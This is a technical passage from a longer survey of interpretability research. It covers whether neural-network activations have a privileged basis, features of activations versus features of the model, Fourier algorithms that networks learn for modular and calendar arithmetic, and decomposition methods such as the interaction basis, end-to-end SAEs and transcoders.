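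Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with a form of gradient descent. The kurtosis rose more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam, but stayed at the Gaussian value throughout training with gradient descent. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is one reason they used such a small model.

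The coordinates in which Adam works can also change what a network learns. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) examines a similar symmetry inside attention heads. A head computes a query from one token and a key from another, and their inner product determines how much information passes between the tokens. Rotating all the queries and keys together leaves these inner products unchanged. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine the heads' attention differed by 56 percent. Muon, a newer algorithm, preserves the symmetry, so outlier coordinates may be less common in models trained with it.

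The outliers result from how a model was trained, and its later layers don't need them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah call the coordinates privileged, but rotating the whole trained model leaves its outputs unchanged. The coordinates are therefore not privileged under the definition used so far, which requires the computation itself to treat a basis differently from rotated versions of it.

### Why neurons are not yet features

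A privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask whether features line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they do. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures. Applying a nonlinearity to each neuron encourages features to line up with neurons, while superposition pushes them out of line, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. If every layer with a privileged basis had one feature per neuron, researchers would not need SAEs for those layers.

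After the ReLU, an MLP multiplies its neuron activations by a matrix, which can combine neurons in any proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The layer's effect on the rest of the network therefore depends on particular combinations of neurons, which need not be sparse, common or easy to notice in the activations.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025, Chughtai and Bushnaq of Apollo Research made this the basis of a general argument against decomposing one layer's activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of a set of activation vectors, and one could define them as the decomposition that takes the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables that the network's computation uses. They suggest making this more precise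 with a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges show which features affect which later ones. The features of the model are those that make the graph of the whole network simplest. Their argument rests on four examples in which the two kinds of feature differ.

In the first, a network computes a function of two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although every input lies on a complicated curve. For instance, it might output x + y on data where y always equals sin x. An analysis of the activations would discover the curve, and the shortest description of an activation vector would be a position along it, but the network would add the two numbers just as well for points off the curve. Text contains far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn, and many of them will show up in its activations even if the network hasn't learned them. Heap and colleagues studied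 an extreme case, in which SAEs found describable latents in untrained transformers.

In another example, the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 atoms would divide the curve into about 500 short segments, each with its own latent. The later layers might instead use 100 directions, which describe most of the curve more coarsely but a few important stretches much more finely. The activations don't show which stretches are important. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that SAEs trained on the residual stream at the start of GPT-2 Small find a family of latents like the SAE's in this example, which together describe a token's position in the text.

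### Coloured shapes and the richness condition

Chughtai and Bushnaq also use a variant of the coloured-shapes example from Leask and colleagues' study. A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles as sums of a colour direction and a shape direction, and later layers read colour and shape separately. As in Leask and colleagues' version, sparsity leads an SAE to learn the four combinations rather than the two colours and two shapes, so its dictionary doesn't match what the later layers use.

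Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, which rules out competitors with a shorter description length, does not apply to the colour and shape atoms because they fail its richness condition. That condition requires inputs that combine each pair of atoms, but no object is both blue and red. It also requires the strengths within each pair to vary, but every blue square here is the same vector. The four combined atoms do meet the condition, because with one active atom per input, each atom only has to occur. The theorem therefore shows that the combined dictionary is the only one with four atoms and one active at a time.

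If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, the data would favour separate colour and shape features, because four combined atoms could no longer reproduce the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that SAEs sometimes find separate features. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, and a combined dictionary needed a latent for every pairing, it would have nine active latents, compared with six for separate features. But Chughtai and Bushnaq add that the later layers might still use the combinations, because a network need not compute with the sparsest description of its activations.

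### Ten neurons that compute a square

The last example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x² for a single number x between 0 and 10. It could use the neurons ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), …, ReLU(x − 9) and the output weights w = (1, 2, 2, …, 2). At x = 3, the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is exact at whole numbers and at most 0.25 too high in between.

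Later layers receive only the inner product of the activations with w, so variation in the nine dimensions orthogonal to w has no effect on the output. Principal component analysis need not find w, because it uses only the activations and not the output weights. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 9) barely affects the leading component because it is zero over nine tenths of the range and never exceeds 1, but its output weight is as large as any. With output weights of (1, 0, …, 0), the layer would compute x instead of x² from the same activations.

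A researcher can inspect w directly in such a small layer, so Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a larger one, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace, which overlaps with many others, and perhaps only one direction in it affects later layers. The directions that an SAE finds in this subspace would tend to activate on inputs related to the function, so they could look interpretable and still have little to do with what the layer passes on.

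Bushnaq makes the more general claim in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model uses need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations. In the squaring layer, for example, the inner product of the activations with w recovers x², but no multiple of w reconstructs the ten activations. An SAE is trained to find directions whose weighted sum reconstructs the activation vector, but a later layer only needs directions whose inner products with that vector give the values it uses.

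### Replies to the argument

Other interpretability researchers accepted many of the examples but thought the conclusion was too strong. One pointed out that researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the activations along its direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. In the squaring layer, adding a vector orthogonal to w has no effect, so the test correctly rejects that direction. The same researcher warned that the direction used to measure a feature can differ from the one used to change it. In the skewed basis of (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, for example, the inner product with (1, −1) gives the first coefficient, but to increase only that coefficient one has to add a multiple of (1, 0). A change can also affect the output through another feature that the network does use.

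Chughtai and Bushnaq's side replied that such tests give some causal evidence, but not enough. A researcher needs to know what the right output would be after the change. A true feature is also hard to tell from a direction close to it. In the squaring layer, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to w changes the output 90 percent as much as w does.

A second researcher found the right direction using gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly. In the squaring layer, the gradient is w for every input, so principal component analysis of the gradients returns w immediately. This answers the original argument but supports it equally, because the gradient depends on the weights after the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq had already listed gradients among the kinds of information that could help. The toy case is unusually easy, since with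 more nonlinear layers the gradient differs from input to input. Someone who had tried to train decompositions on gradient-based measures of influence described them as brittle.

One critic argued that, for the coloured shapes, it makes no difference whether a dictionary has "red" or the pair "red square" and "red circle", because every red object is one of the two. If a later unit outputs 1 for red objects and 0 for others, adding its responses to the two combined latents gives its response to "red". On this view, a network doesn't use human concepts anyway, and researchers only need a good translation. This is close to the permissive attitude, since several translations can be good.

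The answer was that the same defence would justify using the neurons. They describe a layer's activations exactly, and every feature direction is a combination of them, so researchers could in principle work out the network's features from the neurons and the later weights. A decomposition is supposed to identify those features for them. The critic replied that people can at least learn from "red square" that the network represents something red and something square, which they can't learn from a list of neuron values.

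Both sides are partly right, but the two descriptions of the shapes are equivalent only for combinations that occur in the data. In another discussion of SAEs, a participant imagined a network that draws animals from fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. An SAE might learn latents for giraffes and elephants. But suitable values of the fifty variables would make the network draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none, and a researcher who had only the animal latents could not predict this. Another participant doubted that language models resemble this network, because they perform a huge number of tasks and only about one at a time. An SAE with a limited number of latents might then learn the fifty variables, since a thousand animal latents would leave fewer for other tasks.

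### Three meanings of "privileged"

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers call a representation privileged for different reasons. The reason may be symmetry, as with the neurons in a ReLU layer. The representation may consist of the directions that later weights read. Or it may give the simplest causal description of what the network does, which is what Chughtai and Bushnaq mean by features of the model.

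Symmetry, the weights that read a layer, and the simplest causal description can each favor a different decomposition of the same layer. In the squaring layer, symmetry singles out the ten neurons, while the output weights single out w, which combines all ten. The simplest causal description has only one variable, x². In the residual stream, symmetry singles out no direction, but each neuron in a later MLP still reads a definite one. Rotating the whole network would rotate that direction along with the activations. Some decompositions of a layer's activations may therefore be better than others even if the layer has no privileged basis, and neurons may not be the right decomposition even if their basis is privileged.

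Researchers can work out the symmetries from the architecture and the reading directions from the weights, but to find the simplest causal description they need a measure of simplicity. The choice of measure can matter when many later components read the representation.

### Many readers of one vector

A vector in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 entries, and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes the inner product of the vector with its own reading direction. If these directions span the space, they form a frame with four times as many vectors as dimensions. The network's weights fix each direction, but many neurons respond to several unrelated features, so the directions do not necessarily correspond to individual features.

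An attention head determines a subspace and a rule for comparing tokens, but not a basis for its queries and keys. In GPT-2 Small, each head's queries have 64 entries, so they depend on at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys has no effect. If the directions that all the later layers read don't span the whole space, changing the vector along a direction that none of them reads can affect the output only through the rescaling step.

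Different descriptions of the part of the activations that later layers read may suit different later units, like the time and frequency cuts that did not commute. Suppose the coloured shapes use four orthonormal directions for blue, red, square and circle. One group of four later units reads these directions separately. Another group has a unit for each combination, such as ReLU(blue + square − 1), where "blue" and "square" stand for the inner products with those directions. This unit outputs 1 for blue squares and 0 for the other three objects. We can draw an edge from a latent to a unit whenever calculating the unit's output requires the latent's coefficient.

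| Later units | Edges from colour and shape latents | Edges from combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| One for each colour and shape | 4 | 8 |
| One for each combination | 8 | 4 |
| Both groups | 12 | 12 |

The simplest graph determines which dictionary to use when there is only one group of units, but when both groups are present, the dictionaries give equally simple graphs. A dictionary with all eight latents would need only eight edges, but it would be overcomplete, so a blue square would again have more than one exact description and researchers would need another rule to choose its coefficients.

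Chughtai and Bushnaq assume that a network has a definite set of features. This toy network has definite weights, yet two dictionaries of four latents are equally simple when measured by their number of edges. Counting active latents would favour the dictionary of combinations, since each object needs one latent instead of two. A measure based on ease of extension would favour the colour and shape dictionary, because if both blue and red triangles appeared, it would need one new latent, while the combined dictionary might need two, one for each colour.

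## Networks that compute with Fourier components

Researchers can most easily find out which variables a network computes with when the network is small and has a single task, because they can analyse all of its weights. One much-studied task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted those pairs, but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues concluded from the weights and activations that the trained network adds numbers by adding angles.

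### Adding angles

Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa). Counting up by 113 takes the point around the circle exactly k times, so the circle wraps around just as the task requires. The attention and MLP layers multiply the values for a and b and combine the products using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
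sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

This score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

With only one frequency, the correct answer scores barely higher than the best wrong answers. If k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high is 112/113 of a turn away from the correct one, so it scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores lower at the others. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score 1.40. The best wrong answers, 16 too high or too low, would score 2.59, so the margin would increase from 0.0015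 to 2.41.

### Evidence that the network uses these frequencies

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, every function of the numbers 0 to 112 is a sum of Fourier components, so one can take the Fourier transform of any network's weights. The result is evidence about the network only if it has a property that not every such transform has.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network's input weights were concentrated on six of the 56 possible frequencies, and that its later parts used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the outputs were almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55 percent of the size of the whole. Modular addition doesn't require this concentration on a few frequencies,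 since a perfect table of outputs, with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, would give all 56 equal weight.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Random guessing gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
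| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Editing the neuron activations is better evidence about the computation than editing the outputs, which shows only what the outputs consist of. The activation edits show that ten directions out of 512 carry almost everything the output weights use.

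### What the computation leaves open

The computation fixes a plane for each frequency, but not the sine and cosine axes within it. Suppose we rotate the circle by an angle φ, so that a becomes (cos(wa + φ), sin(wa + φ)) and b changes in the same way. The angle for the sum is then w(a + b) + 2φ, and rotating the output weights by 2φ keeps the scores the same.

Working with complex numbers would remove this freedom. Adding 1 to every number modulo 113 is a circular shift, and its eigenvectors, like those of a time-invariant filter, are complex exponentials. Its 113 eigenvalues all differ, so the eigenvectors are unique up to scale. But *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) points out that the Fourier coefficients of network weights come in conjugate pairs, because the weights are real numbers. The exponentials for k and 113 − k always appear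 together, and they span one real plane. The ReLU neurons do respond to particular directions, but Nanda and colleagues found 44 neurons at frequency 14 alone, far more than the two needed for a pair of axes.

The task does not determine which frequencies a network uses. Multiplying every number by 8 modulo 113 keeps all the correct sums correct but turns a wave of frequency 14 into a wave of frequency 1. The choice of frequencies therefore depends on training. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) reports four networks trained on addition modulo 113 from different seeds. One used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. SAE dictionaries trained from different seeds differ in a similar way, but here the frequencies are part of the network's own weights, so a researcher who reported the wrong ones would be mistaken about that network.

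### Clocks and pizzas

Even when two networks place numbers on the same kind of circle, they may compute with it differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer added angles as described above, which they call the clock algorithm. A version with constant attention, which cannot use attention to multiply its inputs, used another method, the pizza algorithm. It starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

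½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint of a and b gives half the angle of their sum. The network then doubles this angle using operations like absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute. The score for answer c becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c), so the correct answer gets a high score only if a and b aren't nearly opposite on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoints cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

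Zhong and colleagues checked this prediction by restricting the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance of its outputs, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. The network answered 33 percent of the problems correctly with one circle and 91 percent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The standard transformer answered every problem correctly with three circles.

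The Fourier transform of the number embeddings looks the same for both algorithms, and so would a dictionary learned from those embeddings, because the algorithms differ only in how later layers combine the two points. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the two as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, so whether the networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. A pizza neuron with frequency 15, for example, responds to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 4 apart. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together identify it, much as a number can be found from its remainders after division by several others.

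### Two readings of networks that combine permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements of a list. Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks using representations, which assign a matrix to every permutation so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle wa, so the clock algorithm is a special case. Their formula explained 95 to 98 percent of the output variance in the four networks for addition modulo 113, but only 59 percent in one network for permutations of five items.

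In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six items and found a different explanation. A subgroup is a set of permutations that is closed under combination, and combining all its members with one fixed permutation gives a coset. For example, the even permutations, which are made of an even number of swaps, form a subgroup, and the odd permutations are its other coset. One kind of neuron adds 1 if the left permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, then adds −1 if the right one is even and 1 if it is odd. After the ReLU, its output is 2 if the left permutation is even and the right one is odd, and 0 otherwise, so an output of 2 means the combined permutation is odd.

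Another kind of neuron helps determine where a particular item ends up. Suppose the right permutation, which acts first, moves item 5 to place j, and the left one moves whatever is in place i to place 1. Item 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron adds 6 − 2i from the left permutation and 2j − 6 from the right to get 2(j − i), which is zero exactly when i = j. The ReLU would also output zero when j is less than i, so the network needs a second neuron with the opposite signs. Five items and five places give 25 such combinations, which together identify every permutation.

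The two explanations overlap more than this disagreement suggests. The 25 statements of the form "item i goes to place j" span a space of only 17 dimensions, so they are overcomplete. The constant function and the matrix entries of the standard representation span the same space, and Chughtai and colleagues found this representation in a network for five items. Both readings can therefore identify the same subspace. The coset reading is more specific about the neurons in it, because it predicts that a neuron's input from each permutation takes only a few distinct values. Stander and colleagues found this pattern in almost every neuron, though most functions in the subspace take many more values. They also warn that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even in a setting this simple.

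### Days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles in language models. They grouped SAE atoms with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. Grouping is necessary because an SAE tends to split a circle among many atoms, as it did with the curve in Chughtai and Bushnaq's example. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, and the months did the same in another's.

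Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. This definition refers only to the activations, so they also tested whether models use the circles, by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of the 144 about months. The researchers then set the position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the day's activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector with the one for the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so a circle in the activations doesn't show that a model can use it for arithmetic.

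Engels and colleagues also thought the circle might represent time continuously, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

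Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When a prompt expressed doubt about which of two days it meant, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's direction rather than around the circle. They concluded that the model has seven separate states, arranged in a circle. In that case, seven atoms pointing at the days would describe the activations better than an angle, even though the plane has only two dimensions. But they caution that low sensitivity may not mark the states a model really uses, and that concepts without natural divisions, such as colour, may behave differently.

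### How language models add numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Fourier analysis on the embeddings for numbers and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined. They found the same peaks even in how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, on the same data. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10, but a linear classifier could read a number's last digit only from the transformer's embeddings.

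Fu and colleagues base their proof on an example in which a number's embedding is its last digit plus its number of tens, so 13 and 40 both become 4. The average embeddings for different last digits still differ, which produces a peak at period 10, but no classifier can tell 13 and 40 apart. They conclude that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading the digit this way. They criticise earlier studies, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from Fourier spectra, but Nanda and colleagues also had the evidence from changing the network.

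Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, changed activations in larger models. They modelled the representation of a number as a helix, made up of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus a straight line. In GPT-J, they ran the model on an addition problem with one number changed, then replaced that number's activation with a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the original activation itself and 6.13 when they used the same number of principal components. On three other tasks, such as integer division, the principal components did better than the helix, so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix leaves out.

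Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add with the clock algorithm, because a helix for a + b appears at the last token. But the pizza algorithm also starts with circles for a and b and ends with a cosine and sine of the sum, so the helix alone doesn't show how the models combine the two numbers.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, showed that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers, without using the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. They copied the part of the activation that carries the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never output a month. It also gave different answers for sums of 9 and 21, which both correspond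 to September and would be at the same point on a circle of twelve months.

This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' results for days. Changing a day's position on its circle showed that later layers get the day from the circle, but not that they do the addition there. Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum at the last token, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until several layers later.

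Feucht and colleagues traced the model's addition largely to 28 neurons in one layer, which work in groups with periods from 2 to 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum on that group's circle. Switching off all 28 cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer only lowered it to 86 percent. They also found the circles for plain addition and used them to change the model's answers about months, days and hours. They had to make the new Fourier components ten times as large as the originals, so these components may not fully control the rest of the computation.

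## Decompositions trained on the network's computation

Analysing all the weights, as Nanda and colleagues did for their addition network, is much harder for larger networks. Researchers have therefore tried training decompositions with objectives that depend on what the network does with an activation vector as well as on the vector itself. This should exclude decompositions that describe the activations well but have nothing to do with the later layers. It may not make the result less dependent on the random seed and the researcher's settings, because an objective can exclude many decompositions and still leave several that satisfy it equally well.

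### The interaction basis

The Fourier basis makes the matrix of every time-invariant filter diagonal. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a basis that does something similar for the layers of a network. They started from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and they wanted a description that does not depend on which setting training happens to reach. For a layer with activation vector h, their interaction basis takes three steps:

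1. Average hhᵀ over the data. Drop the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, since no activation vector extends in those directions, and rescale the rest until all have the same average energy. This step is called whitening.
2. For every input, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of each network output with respect to each remaining coordinate. Average JᵀJ over the data.
3. Rotate the coordinates to the eigenvectors of this average. Drop those with eigenvalue zero, because small movements along them don't change the output.

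This works for the earlier example of ten neurons that compute x². The output is ⟨w, h⟩ for fixed weights w, so the slopes are the same for every input and the matrix in step 3 has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The interaction basis therefore has a single coordinate, a multiple of ⟨w, h⟩, which principal component analysis may not find. If the map between two layers is linear, the basis also makes it diagonal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether the basis disentangles nonlinear layers in general.

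The method gives the same basis, apart from the signs of its axes, even if a researcher first multiplies all the activations by an invertible matrix and adjusts the next layer's weights to match. Whitening undoes the multiplication except for a rotation or reflection, and the eigenvectors in step 3 then determine the rotation. The basis can differ more if two eigenvalues are equal.

The method can fail to separate two features when their eigenvalues are equal. Suppose that blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles are equally common. If we measure activations from their average, colour is a number c that is 1 or −1, and shape is another such number s. If the network outputs c and s, the two eigenvalues are equal, and (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2 satisfy the method's criteria as well as c and s do. If the network outputs 2c and s, colour affects the output more strongly than shape,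 so the eigenvalues differ and the basis consists of colour and shape.

When the method gives a unique answer, this is partly because it requires the features to be uncorrelated. Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated, and they stay uncorrelated under any rotation. The features for French and Quebec French are correlated, so the method can't return both. It also can't return more features than the layer has dimensions.

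### Tests of the local version

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a variant that uses the gradients of the next layer's features instead of those of the network's final outputs. The method works backwards from the last layer and scales each feature by its effect on the next layer. The researchers built a graph with an edge for each interaction between features in adjacent layers, removed the weakest edges until performance fell below a set limit, and compared the result with that of principal component analysis.

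The first test of the local interaction basis used five transformers, each trained from a different seed on addition modulo 113. In the middle layer, principal component analysis returned about 14 features with no apparent effect on the output across the five networks, while the local interaction basis returned 3. But its features were no more likely than the principal components to follow a single frequency. It needed fewer edges than principal component analysis across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three of them.

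The local interaction basis succeeded most clearly on small image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, where it needed fewer edges in every layer of all five networks. At each layer, a single direction carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which principal component analysis spread over several. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, the network's accuracy at naming the exact class rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. The later layers therefore seem to use this direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

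The local interaction basis did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 Small, its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others examined had no clear meaning, and the principal components looked much the same. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1. The local interaction basis did slightly better, but the results were noisy. The researchers suspect the method failed because it assumes no more features than dimensions, and they hope to develop an overcomplete version.

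The five seeds don't test whether the method is repeatable, since each seed produced a different network. For one network and one dataset, the method has no random starting weights that could change the answer, but it does depend on a sample of data and some approximations. For GPT-2, Bushnaq and colleagues took the slopes from only 500 text sequences. This could matter when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because a small change in the sample could then turn the pair of features a long way. For example, the eigenvectors of [1, 0; 0, 1.01] lie along the axes, while those of [1, 0.01; 0.01, 1] are at 45 degrees to them.

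### Preserving the network's output

Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error in the SAE loss. They put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation vector, ran the rest of the network with its weights frozen, and compared the predictions with the original ones. The loss is

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

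where y is the network's original probability distribution over the next token and ŷ is the distribution with the SAE inserted. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The second term is the usual L1 penalty, with weight φ.

An SAE can preserve the network's predictions while changing how the network computes them. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version, whose loss includes the squared error in the activations of all later layers. They compared both versions with ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and each SAE started with 46,080 atoms. The three SAEs below raise the model's loss by similar amounts from 3.139, its value without an SAE.

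| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as an end-to-end dictionary for the same performance. Enlarging the ordinary SAE's dictionary to 76,800 atoms, or doubling its training data, didn't noticeably narrow the gap. Atoms in the end-to-end dictionaries were also less similar to their nearest neighbours, which suggests that these dictionaries divided features less finely. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

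The ordinary SAEs in this study were robust to a change of seed, but Braun and colleagues found that two SAEs with different seeds, trained only to match the output, learned quite different atoms. These SAEs also changed the activations in later layers far more than the ordinary SAEs did. The researchers concluded that many different sets of features can produce the same output by different paths through the network. Their ordinary SAEs used an L1 penalty, so the gap in consistency might be smaller for TopK SAEs, which agree less between seeds.

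In the squaring layer, matching the network's output does not determine the atoms. The later layers use only ⟨w, h⟩, where w = (1, 2, 2, …, 2), so an end-to-end SAE can use a single latent with any atom, as long as the reconstruction has the right inner product with w. It could give the atom (1, 0, …, 0) the coefficient x², or the atom (0, 1, 0, …, 0) the coefficient x²/2. At x = 3, the reconstructions are (9, 0, …, 0) and (0, 4.5, 0, …, 0). Both give the correct output of 9, but neither is close to the true activations (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0).

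In this case, an L1 penalty selects the atom along w, because among atoms of length one it has the largest inner product with w and therefore needs the smallest coefficient, about x²/6.1. Limiting only the number of active latents would not favor this atom. The choice of atom therefore depends on the sparsity measure, even though the computation determines how the latent must depend on the activations.

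Different seeds again produced similar atoms when the loss included the later layers' activations. One likely reason is that reconstruction errors persist in the residual stream and so affect the later activations that the second version has to match. If this is right, the similarity comes mostly from reconstructing activations, which end-to-end training was meant to avoid. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may encourage features that matter less to the output. Most of the second version's atoms were fairly close to those of an ordinary SAE, but one group was very different.

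### Predicting a layer's output from its input

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate one MLP layer. It has the same form as an SAE, but its loss compares its output with the MLP's output instead of with its own input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

Here x is the MLP's input and TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the latent responds to x, and a decoder vector, which the latent scales by that response and adds to the output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to trace how features in one layer produce features in another.

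Ordinary SAEs make this difficult. A latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through very many neurons, whose slopes change with the input. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent on one text without learning whether it would do so on others. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one on the same token is

z × ⟨d, e⟩

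where z is the earlier latent's coefficient, d is its decoder vector, and e is the later latent's encoder vector. Only z depends on the text. If ⟨d, e⟩ is 0.5, the earlier latent contributes half its coefficient on every text. Contributions through attention heads need a longer formula, which also includes the attention between tokens.

Researchers can interpret some latents from the model's weights, without reading any examples. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one latent's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were word endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the latent seemed to respond to Polish and similar surnames.

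Transcoders didn't seem to be less interpretable than SAEs. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as good as SAEs at balancing sparsity against preserving the model's predictions. High scores on these measures don't show that transcoders trained from different seeds would learn the same latents, because SAEs with very different dictionaries can score similarly.

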